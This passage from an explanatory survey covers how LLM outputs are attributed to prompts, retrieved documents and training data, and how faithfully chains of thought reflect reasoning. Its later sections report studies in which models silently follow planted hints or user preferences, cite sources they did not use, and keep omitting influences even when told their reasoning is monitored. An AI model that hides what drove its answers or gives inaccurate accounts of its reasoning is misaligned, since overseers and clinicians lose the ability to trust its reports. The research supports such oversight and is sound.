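If the doctor then discovers that the blood pressure reading was wrong, the recommendation is still supported if either fact alone was enough, but not if both were needed. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the doctor can't use them to tell which one applies. A counterfactual explanation can distinguish the two cases if the search includes changing pairs of facts together.

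### Faster methods, and whether they agree

If the model's token probabilities are available, software can avoid sampling error by keeping the answer fixed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by comparing the probability of the original response $r$ with and without that token:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ without token } \mu)}$$

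If removing a token makes the response a hundred times less likely, the score is about 4.6. No new answers are necessary.

For systems that return only text, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing two sets of sampled answers. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then estimates how much the two sets differ and whether chance could explain the difference. It also needs no classifier.

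Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, trained a small network to predict which sentences in a prompt influenced a chosen sentence in the answer. Once trained on a particular model's outputs, the network needs no further runs of that model, which saves compute. However, it relies on patterns in earlier prompts and answers, and the researchers call their approach observational, not causal. Most patients' heart conditions probably affect advice about their heart drugs, so a network trained on such cases might identify the atrial fibrillation entry in the verapamil record as an influence, even though deleting it changed nothing.

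Rezaee and colleagues also checked whether existing methods agreed on which facts most influenced a chosen sentence in biographies that Llama-3.1-8B had written from lists of facts. One method removed each fact in turn and measured how much less likely the sentence became. LIME's top fact was among that method's top two 76% of the time. For attention rollout, which traces the model's attention weights through its layers, the figure was 12%. A developer who uses only one method may therefore get an answer that conflicts with another method's.

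### Which words shaped which part of an image?

People often want to know about one region of a generated image. For example, a radiologist may ask whether any word in the prompt caused an unexpected shadow on the left lung in a generated chest X-ray. Many text-to-image models contain attention components that link regions of the picture to words in the prompt. DAAM, one of the methods in Dehghani's review, turns these links into a heat map for each word, which requires access to the model's internals. The map shows which regions the model linked to a word, but removing the word might change a different part of the picture.

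Dehghani also applied gSMILE to models that edit a photograph according to written instructions. gSMILE keeps the photograph the same, removes words from the instruction, and uses an image model's representation of the edited picture's content to measure how much it changes. For "Transform the weather to make it snowing", Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snow only when the instruction included "snowing". Each word gets one score for the whole picture, so the score can't show where in the picture the word had its effect.

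Perturbation can answer the radiologist's question if the software also controls the random noise from which the image starts. The software can generate the X-ray twice from the same noise, with and without "enlarged heart" in the prompt, and compare the two images region by region. If the shadow remains without the phrase, the phrase wasn't necessary for it. The noise plays a part if changing it makes the shadow appear or disappear while the prompt stays the same. The software needs to repeat the comparison with different starting noise, because one pair of images may be unusual. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have developed similar ways to hold the randomness fixed for text.

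In *PXGen*, Huang, Weng and Yang (2025) explain an image generator with example pictures instead of prompt words. They demonstrated the method on variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short code and rebuild it from that code. PXGen gives each example, or "anchor", two scores. One measures how ordinary the anchor's code is for the model, and the other measures how accurately the model rebuilds the picture. PXGen groups the anchors by these scores, and an algorithm selects a few representative ones from each group for people to view.

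The researchers trained a model only on handwritten 0s and then showed it other digits. It gave some of them ordinary codes but redrew them as 0s, which the researchers call "model delusion". It redrew some 1s accurately even though their codes were unusual. The researchers also used PXGen to choose the most representative training pictures. Retraining a model on these pictures produced images closer to the original model's than retraining on pictures chosen by VAE-TracIn, an older method that traces the influence of training examples.

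These examples help a developer learn what a generator can and can't draw. They don't explain the shadow on the X-ray, and the models in the demonstration took no text prompts. Huang and colleagues describe PXGen as a black-box method that also works with diffusion models, but the demonstration used the autoencoder's own codes, which a commercial image service is unlikely to provide.

### Why an influential phrase may not be the reason

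Suppose the heart failure entry passes every check. Masking it removes the advice to stop verapamil, this happens consistently over many runs, and a paraphrase of similar length has no such effect. The model may have applied the rule that verapamil is dangerous in heart failure, or it may have learned only that "verapamil" and "heart failure" often appear near the word "avoid". The entry affected the advice in both cases, but the medical rule is the reason for the advice only in the first.

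More perturbations can help show whether the model is applying the rule or reacting to the words "heart failure". The developer could replace those words with a heart scan result that implies the condition without naming it. A model that applies the rule should still object to the drug. The developer could also write "no history of heart failure", which keeps the words but reverses the meaning, and the objection should disappear. Passing both tests would be good evidence that the model responds to the patient's condition, but it wouldn't reveal the steps by which the model reached its advice.

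The cause may also lie outside the prompt. For the headline "Netanyahu government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel", all ten of Llama's articles leaned right, and the search found no explanation. The search may have run out of time, but Goethals and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are poorly suited to explaining a system's default behaviour. If a model leans right regardless of the headline, changing the headline won't reveal why, and researchers would need to examine the model's training instead.

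## Can the content be traced to documents and training data?

If the user's prompt doesn't explain a statement in the output, the statement may come from a retrieved document or from the model's training. Many systems cite sources to show where their statements come from. A reader may assume that a cited source exists, that it supports the statement, and that the model wrote the statement because of it, but each assumption needs a different check.

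Suppose a model writes, "Low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day, reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia" (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy), and cites a clinical guideline from its prompt. A doctor can open the guideline and confirm that it recommends this dose for this purpose. But the advice is common in medical writing, so the model may well have learned it in training. If the software removes the guideline from the prompt and the model still writes the same sentence, the guideline probably wasn't the cause.

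This matters less to a doctor checking the sentence than to the hospital, which supplies guidelines so that the model's answers will follow them. If a new edition recommends a different dose, a model that answers from memory may keep writing 81 mg and cite the new edition. The hospital could not have foreseen this error by checking that the old citations supported the old answers.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A document can also cause a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads 81 mg in a guideline as 810 mg, the guideline is the source of the error, but a search for documents that support 810 mg won't find that guideline.

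### How systems attach citations

Some systems write the answer first and then look for documents that fit it. Others retrieve documents and include them in the prompt, but still choose the citations in a separate search after writing the answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that in both cases the citations don't reflect how the model wrote the answer. Many systems instead prompt the model to insert citations as it writes. These can be faithful, but the model can also answer from memory and then cite a document that looks similar to its answer, which the researchers call post-rationalisation.

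Researchers tested for post-rationalisation by copying words from an answer into a document that the model hadn't cited, and found it in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control. In one test, they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

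The model cited the passages containing the planted words for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, it never cited those passages for those statements. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited clearly better than the original model, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

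The experiment shows that a few copied words can sometimes redirect a citation, so a hospital can't assume that the model used the document it cites. The percentages don't measure how many citations are unfaithful, though. A model could take its answer from the passage about Ledger and still choose the citation by matching words, and a citation that didn't move could still have been added after the answer.

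### Removing passages with ContextCite

Another approach is to ignore the model's own citations and measure what happens when parts of the retrieved text are missing, much as a developer can with the user's prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, automated this in four steps:

1. The software splits the retrieved text into pieces, usually sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them and calculates how likely the model would be to give its original answer, word for word, from the rest.
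3. It repeats this with other random selections.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the answer's probability from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

If $v_j$ is 1 when sentence $j$ is present and 0 when it is missing, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, the formula is

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

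The left side, called the logit, maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, which suits a formula that adds up weights. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. This works well here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough. The user can also ask about a single statement, and $f$ is then the probability of that statement given the part of the answer before it.

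Suppose, as an invented example, that the system retrieves two guidelines that both give the aspirin dose. The model writes "81 mg" with a probability of 0.90 if it has at least one guideline and 0.05 if it has neither (logits of about 2.2 and −2.9). Removing either guideline alone changes nothing, so scoring them this way gives both zero. A plain linear fit to all four combinations of guidelines present or absent gives each a score of about 2.6, which correctly identifies both as sources. But the fit also wrongly predicts that removing just one would lower the logit by about 2.6.

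If the model learned the dose in training, it might write it with a probability of 0.88 even without the guidelines. Removing them then lowers the logit only from 2.2 to 2.0, and both scores are close to zero. ContextCite can therefore show that a cited source supports a statement but didn't cause the model to write it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the effect of removing further random sets of sentences, which measures faithfulness rather than plausibility. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Each set of sentences requires another run of the model, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, such as calculating the effects on a smaller model. *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that its shortcuts are faster but somewhat less faithful.

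### How often do cited sources exist?

A model that writes references from memory often gets them wrong. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care, with web search switched off. Of the 300 references, 55.0% contained an error and 28.3% didn't exist. The share of invented references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

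Web search seems to reduce citation errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions with web search available. They classed 7.13% of the 2,736 references as fabricated, and only 49.34% were correct in every detail. Some of the "fabricated" studies may exist, because the category included any study missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research. The students also didn't record when ChatGPT searched.

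Asking for a longer list may also make invented references more likely. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* covered four topics in cardiology. No tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten, but when the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh place.

For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document and less famous cases, which take longer to check. The researchers also identified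 over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations.

### How often do sources support the statement?

A model can give a real, accurate reference that doesn't support its statement. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers weren't fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

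Statements are often partly supported, so the result depends on how a study counts them. *MedCite* (2025) gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Citation recall is the average score over statements, and it is low when the answer contains unsupported statements. Citation precision averages over the citations and is low when many of them are useless. An answer can have high precision and low recall if it cites one statement well and leaves the others uncited.

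Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used a stricter standard. They gave 14 models sections of American heart and diabetes guidelines, asked 222 questions answerable from the guidelines, and told the models to support every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked whether the quotations were genuine, and an LLM judged whether they supported every detail. On a sample of 70 claims, the LLM agreed closely with two of the researchers. The table gives the results for five models as shares of all their claims.

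| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports every detail | Supported after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one claim, Claude Opus 5 recommended telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The guideline sentence it quoted gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A busy doctor who sees a genuine quotation with the right drug and dose could easily miss that the starting week is missing.

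Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least partial support, so its low figure doesn't mean that most of them were wrong. When another LLM searched the sections the model had read, it usually found the missing evidence, so the model had often just quoted too little. But evidence somewhere in a long guideline isn't much use to a doctor if the citation doesn't lead to it. The conditions were also favourable, since the guidelines always contained an answer.

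Legal citations raise the same problem. One court filing correctly cited the case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but attributed a quotation to it that doesn't appear in the opinion. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether LLMs can detect citations that don't support the point they're cited for, using genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs with either the case or only the page number changed. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic.

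Stricter checkers also raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o detected 60.6% of citations to the wrong page but wrongly flagged 34.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 detected 36.5% and wrongly flagged 4.1%. Even a perfect checker might not have scored 100%, since legal analysts disagreed with 12% to 16% of the test's labels. Liu and colleagues found similar problems with an agent that used GPT-5 to look up citations. It detected 84.4% of the errors they had inserted into briefs, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

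Specialist legal products have done better than general chatbots. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI, 33% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% from GPT-4 were false or misgrounded. These are the best-known figures, but the tests date from May 2024 (LLRX, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, 2026). A later benchmark, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions, and LawNext (2025) reported that the AI products were more accurate. This is good evidence that the products can find the law, but the benchmark didn't cover formatted citations.

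A source that says exactly what a legal brief claims may still not be enough in court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the source must also be valid legal authority for the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the case. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, health information has a similar requirement, because a sound study of one group of patients may be a poor guide to treating another.

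### Matching claims to evidence with PaperTrail

Some interfaces try to make these checks easier. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes one for researchers who ask an LLM about scientific papers. Before anyone asks a question, an LLM breaks the papers into claims, and the software finds sentences that may be evidence for each. An LLM then breaks each chatbot answer into claims and matches them with relevant claims from the papers. The reader can click on a claim in the answer to see its match. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims that it leaves out.

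The red cards can reveal omissions, which ordinary citations can't. In the verapamil case, the most important fact was missing from the advice, so checking a citation for every sentence would not have led the doctor to it. However, PaperTrail can miss claims. In tests on two existing datasets, it recovered 62% and 88% of the claims that others had identified.

In the main study, 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited two texts that an LLM had drafted about Mars exploration. Each person edited one text with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Their average trust in the LLM was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the other interface, but they didn't edit the text more with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. They also rated PaperTrail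 as less usable.

Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process each new question. More than half mentioned the lack of time. The amount of editing is also a crude measure, because someone who checks a paragraph carefully and finds it correct won't edit it. The study didn't measure whether people removed more errors.

PaperTrail compares finished texts, so it can analyse answers from any LLM. But this also means it can show only that a paper supports a claim, not that the model got the claim from that paper. To show where the model got the claim, a researcher would have to combine PaperTrail with a method like ContextCite.

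### Tracing an answer to its training data

If removing the retrieved documents doesn't change the aspirin sentence, the next place to look is the training data. The obvious experiment would be to train the model again without a particular document and see whether the sentence becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for every document, so statisticians' influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training document $z$ and a generated statement $s$, the influence is

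$$I(z, s) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each $\nabla_\theta$ term is a gradient, which lists how quickly the log-probability of a text rises as each parameter increases. If the gradients for the document $z$ and the statement $s$ point in similar directions, training on $z$ also makes $s$ more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current parameters, and its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise that error.

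Suppose a toy model has one parameter, the gradients are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 4. The influence is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. With 1,000 training documents, removing this one would lower the statement's log-probability by about 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.0015.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that removing one document changes the parameters only slightly. Large models often don't meet the first condition. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that researchers have also used linear formulas like ContextCite's to attribute a model's behaviour to training examples. Fitting one directly requires training many models on different selections of the data, which is feasible only for small models.

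A generated statement may not trace back to a single document. If thousands of pages mention 81 mg of aspirin, removing any one of them would hardly change the output, even though the model learned the dose from all of them together. A document could also have a high influence on the output without mentioning aspirin, perhaps because it is written in the style of a guideline.

Exact text matching is much simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. Because the list is sorted, the tool can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes only about 40 steps for a trillion positions. It looks for the longest matching phrases, then ranks the documents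 that contain them using BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document's words match a query.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the output, since a phrase like "reduces the risk of" appears almost everywhere. A statement without a match isn't necessarily invented, because the model may have paraphrased what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Every changed name broke up the match, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

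The methods in this section need very different access:

| Method | What it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the cited passage | Whether it supports the statement | The document |
| ContextCite | How much each retrieved sentence raised the answer's probability | Control of the retrieved text, and the probability of a given answer |
| Exact text matching | Whether the same words were in the training data | The training data |
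| Influence functions | Roughly how much a training document raised the answer's probability | The training data and the model's parameters |

Outsiders can't use either training-data method on a closed model. The company keeps the parameters on its own servers, because anyone who had them could run the model without paying. It also rarely releases the training data, which can be commercially valuable and may contain material the company has no right to republish. Many downloadable models have the same problem, because their developers publish the parameters but not the data. OLMoTrace is possible because the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, publishes both. Searching the public web for the aspirin sentence is a poor substitute, because finding it on a page doesn't show that the company trained on that page.

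### What a record of an agent's steps must hold

An agent may consult dozens of documents before it answers, and citations in the final text cover only some of them. Suppose an agent reviews the medicines of the woman on verapamil, searches her records and a guideline, and advises stopping the drug. Months later, an auditor wants to know why it overlooked her heart rate. The agent may have found a cardiologist's letter explaining the prescription and failed to use it, the search may have missed a letter that was in her records, or nobody may have written one.

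The hospital would fix each of these problems differently, but the advice and its citations could look the same in every case. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two reviewers examined 96 answers from an agent that searched the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. When the cited documents didn't adequately support an answer, the reviewers classified the cause as a reasoning failure, a retrieval failure or a gap in the patient's record. To do this, they had to see the documents the agent had retrieved but not cited.

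To reconstruct a decision, an auditor therefore needs a record that contains at least:

- the exact text that the model received at each step, and everything it wrote in response
- the model's version and settings
- every search or other tool call, with its time, its full results and any errors
- a copy of each document as it stood at the time, since web pages and patient records change
- every approval or correction by a person, and the action that followed.

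The exact text given to the model matters because agents often summarise earlier steps to save space. If a summary left out the cardiologist's letter, someone who saw only a log of search results would think the model had ignored the letter, when it didn't have the letter as it wrote the advice. Only a copy of the whole patient record, including what the search didn't return, can show whether the search failed or the letter didn't exist. A log with this much private information needs the same protection from the hospital as the patient record.

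Even a complete record can't show why the agent searched for "verapamil" and not for "heart rate", or why the model passed over a letter that was in its prompt. The agent may have written down a reason, but Khan and Bhuyan cite earlier research in which two search agents' written reasoning didn't always match their searches or their answers.

With the record, the auditor can restore the prompt from just before the advice, add the missing letter, and run the model repeatedly to see whether it still advises stopping verapamil. If it doesn't, better retrieval would probably have prevented the error. This works only if the same version of the model is still available, and the company decides how long a closed model stays available.

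## Does a model's own account of its reasoning say how it reached the answer?

An agent often writes down reasons as it works, and the auditor in the verapamil case might hope to learn from them why the agent overlooked the patient's heart rate. How much the auditor can learn depends on when the model wrote the reasons and whether the auditor is reading the model's own words.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write chains of thought that are hundreds of steps long. Many commercial systems hide the chain of thought and show users a summary, which a different model may have written. If atrial fibrillation isn't in the summary, the doctor can't tell whether it was in the chain of thought.

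A model gives a justification after the answer, when someone asks for its reasons. Sun treats such free-text rationales as a separate form of explanation from chain of thought. A justification comes too late to have influenced the answer. It could still describe the causes correctly, but it can also be wrong. Internal analysis of one model doing mental arithmetic contradicted the method the model later gave for its answer.

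### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought isn't an adequate explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. Their example is a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the sides to reach 30 cm. The working is correct and easy to follow. To count as a faithful explanation it must meet four conditions:

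| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Changing the 13 to another number still leads to 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the reasoning | The prompt contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model answers 32 without mentioning the hint |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause | The model also remembered the answer from training and doesn't mention this |
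| Soundness | The steps follow correct standards of reasoning | The model writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 |

A chain of thought can meet these conditions without describing every computation in the network, as long as it gives the important causes and how they fit together.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four necessary, but they also accept that a faithful text may contain bad reasoning, because the model may have reasoned badly. A hospital's auditor needs an accurate record of such mistakes. It makes more sense to use soundness to judge the model's reasoning, and the other three conditions to judge whether the text describes that reasoning faithfully.

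### Planting a hint

The most common test checks whether a chain of thought mentions a cause that the researchers put there themselves:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
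4. A judge, usually another LLM, reads each chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old. The same year, James Chua and Owain Evans reported rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable reasoning training.

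*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A model's family and training were better predictors than its size of how often it acknowledged the hints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two other models on difficult science questions.

| Model | Hint acknowledged | Reported by |
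|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Yanda Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Yanda Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | Chua and Evans |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | Young |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | Jia and colleagues |

Some of the models in the 2026 studies do much better than the two from early 2025, but the studies used different hints and judges, so the table doesn't measure progress. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 are 20 points apart. When Young classified the same cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other little more than chance would predict.

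How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the type of hint. Across the models Young tested, the chain of thought acknowledged the user's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but a hint about the model's own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Leaving out a helpful hint can still mislead a doctor, because if the model adopts a colleague's correct diagnosis from the notes without saying so, the doctor may believe that two independent opinions agree.

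Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and focus on the question. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

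A doctor's AI assistant may pick up a preference from an email or stored profile it looked up rather than from the doctor's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters on 15 downloadable models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information showing that the user is liberal or conservative. This information appears either in the user's message or in a tool call's result, and it is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

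A chain of thought can mention that the user is conservative and never say that the answer will be slanted to suit. Gema and colleagues therefore counted only explicit decisions to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and $V$ is the share of those whose chain of thought states the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

$$U = F\,(1 - V)$$

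For example, if half of all answers follow the preference and the chain of thought mentions it in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the preference without the chain of thought mentioning it.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The 11 models that Gema and colleagues checked could all identify the preference more than 80% of the time, so this wasn't because they failed to understand the raw material. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

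The experiment covered preferences, not medical facts, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model make it. But the information was worded identically in the message and the tool result, so the difference must come from how it was delivered. Testing a hospital agent only with hints typed into the doctor's message would probably make its chain of thought look more complete than it is in practice.

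### Corrupting or cutting a step

Hint tests mainly check completeness. To check causal relevance and dependence, researchers alter the chain of thought. They may cut it off early, rephrase it, insert a mistake, or replace it with dots. If the answer depends on the text, cutting the text short or inserting a mistake should often change the answer, but rephrasing should not.

Suppose someone changes the triangle's third side from 13 to 15, deletes everything after that step, and lets the model continue. The model may add 15 and answer 32 cm, point out the mistake and answer 30 cm, or use 13 without comment and answer 30 cm. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of test on more than 21,000 altered chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, a small model, using only questions it had originally answered correctly. The model followed the planted mistake to a wrong answer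 in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

The maths problems contained altered numbers and the other tasks contained misleading statements, so the kind of mistake could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of mistake on both sorts of task. Misleading statements on the easy maths problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in difficult arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time, so difficulty clearly mattered more. This supports one defence of chain of thought, that a model has to use its written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them.

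An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the text was irrelevant. A model that ignores the planted 15 may still be using its written reasoning, because it can recalculate the square root from the "169" in the step before. Barez and colleagues also mention that a network may contain several routes to the same answer, so that one takes over when a researcher blocks another. Both problems make a chain of thought look less important than it is. Conversely, an answer may change only because the altered text is so unlike anything the model would write.

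Jia and Mu conclude that a chain of thought has little value for monitoring easy or hard tasks. They argue that the model's answer doesn't depend on it when the task is easy, and that mistakes spread before anyone can step in when the task is hard. Their conclusion about hard tasks is too pessimistic for many high-stakes uses. A hospital, for example, can have a doctor or a second model read the reasoning before anyone changes a prescription.

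### Removing the knowledge behind a step

A third kind of test changes the model instead of the text. Researchers take one step from the model's chain of thought, such as the use of Pythagoras's theorem, and train the model until it is unlikely to produce that step, while limiting changes to its other behaviour. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the knowledge in that step probably contributed to the original answer. They repeat this for every step, starting each time from the original model.

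This test requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't run it on a closed commercial system. It removes only knowledge that the chain of thought contains, so it can't find a cause that the chain of thought leaves out. The model also answers without a chain of thought during the test, so a positive result shows that the model used the knowledge but doesn't show that writing it down affected the answer.

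### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete reasoning texts as unfaithful. A text may omit the hint simply because any readable account leaves many things out.

When the hint test was repeated on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. The failures were then given two other tests. Replacing the chain of thought with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In the knowledge-removal test, at least half of the chains of thought from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that influenced the answer. This test is easy to pass, however, because one influential step is enough for the whole chain of thought to count as faithful.

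In another experiment, the researchers generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains of thought would mention the hint. If each has a chance $q$ of doing so, this is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With 16 attempts, the chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor's hint at least once was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with more attempts as a sign that the single texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a 13% chance of a mention in each attempt is enough to produce that result. A doctor normally reads only one chain of thought, and at that rate it would leave out the hint 87% of the time, so the finding isn't very reassuring. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in the prompt's formatting.

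Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain of thought. The basic idea is to give the model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there. If the answer still moves towards the hinted option, the reasoning must have carried the hint's influence. They found such effects even when the reasoning never mentions the hint, so this reasoning influences the answer rather than just being added after the model has decided.

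A chain of thought that affects the answer can still mislead. Suppose a senior consultant's preference for stopping verapamil leads a model to write four paragraphs about the drug's risks, and those paragraphs lead it to recommend stopping. The text affected the recommendation, but it doesn't tell the doctor why the model considered only the risks. In terms of the four conditions, the reasoning is causally relevant but incomplete, and the missing cause is the one the doctor most needs to know. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false, but an important omission may do as much harm as a false statement when someone is deciding whether to trust the advice.

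### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

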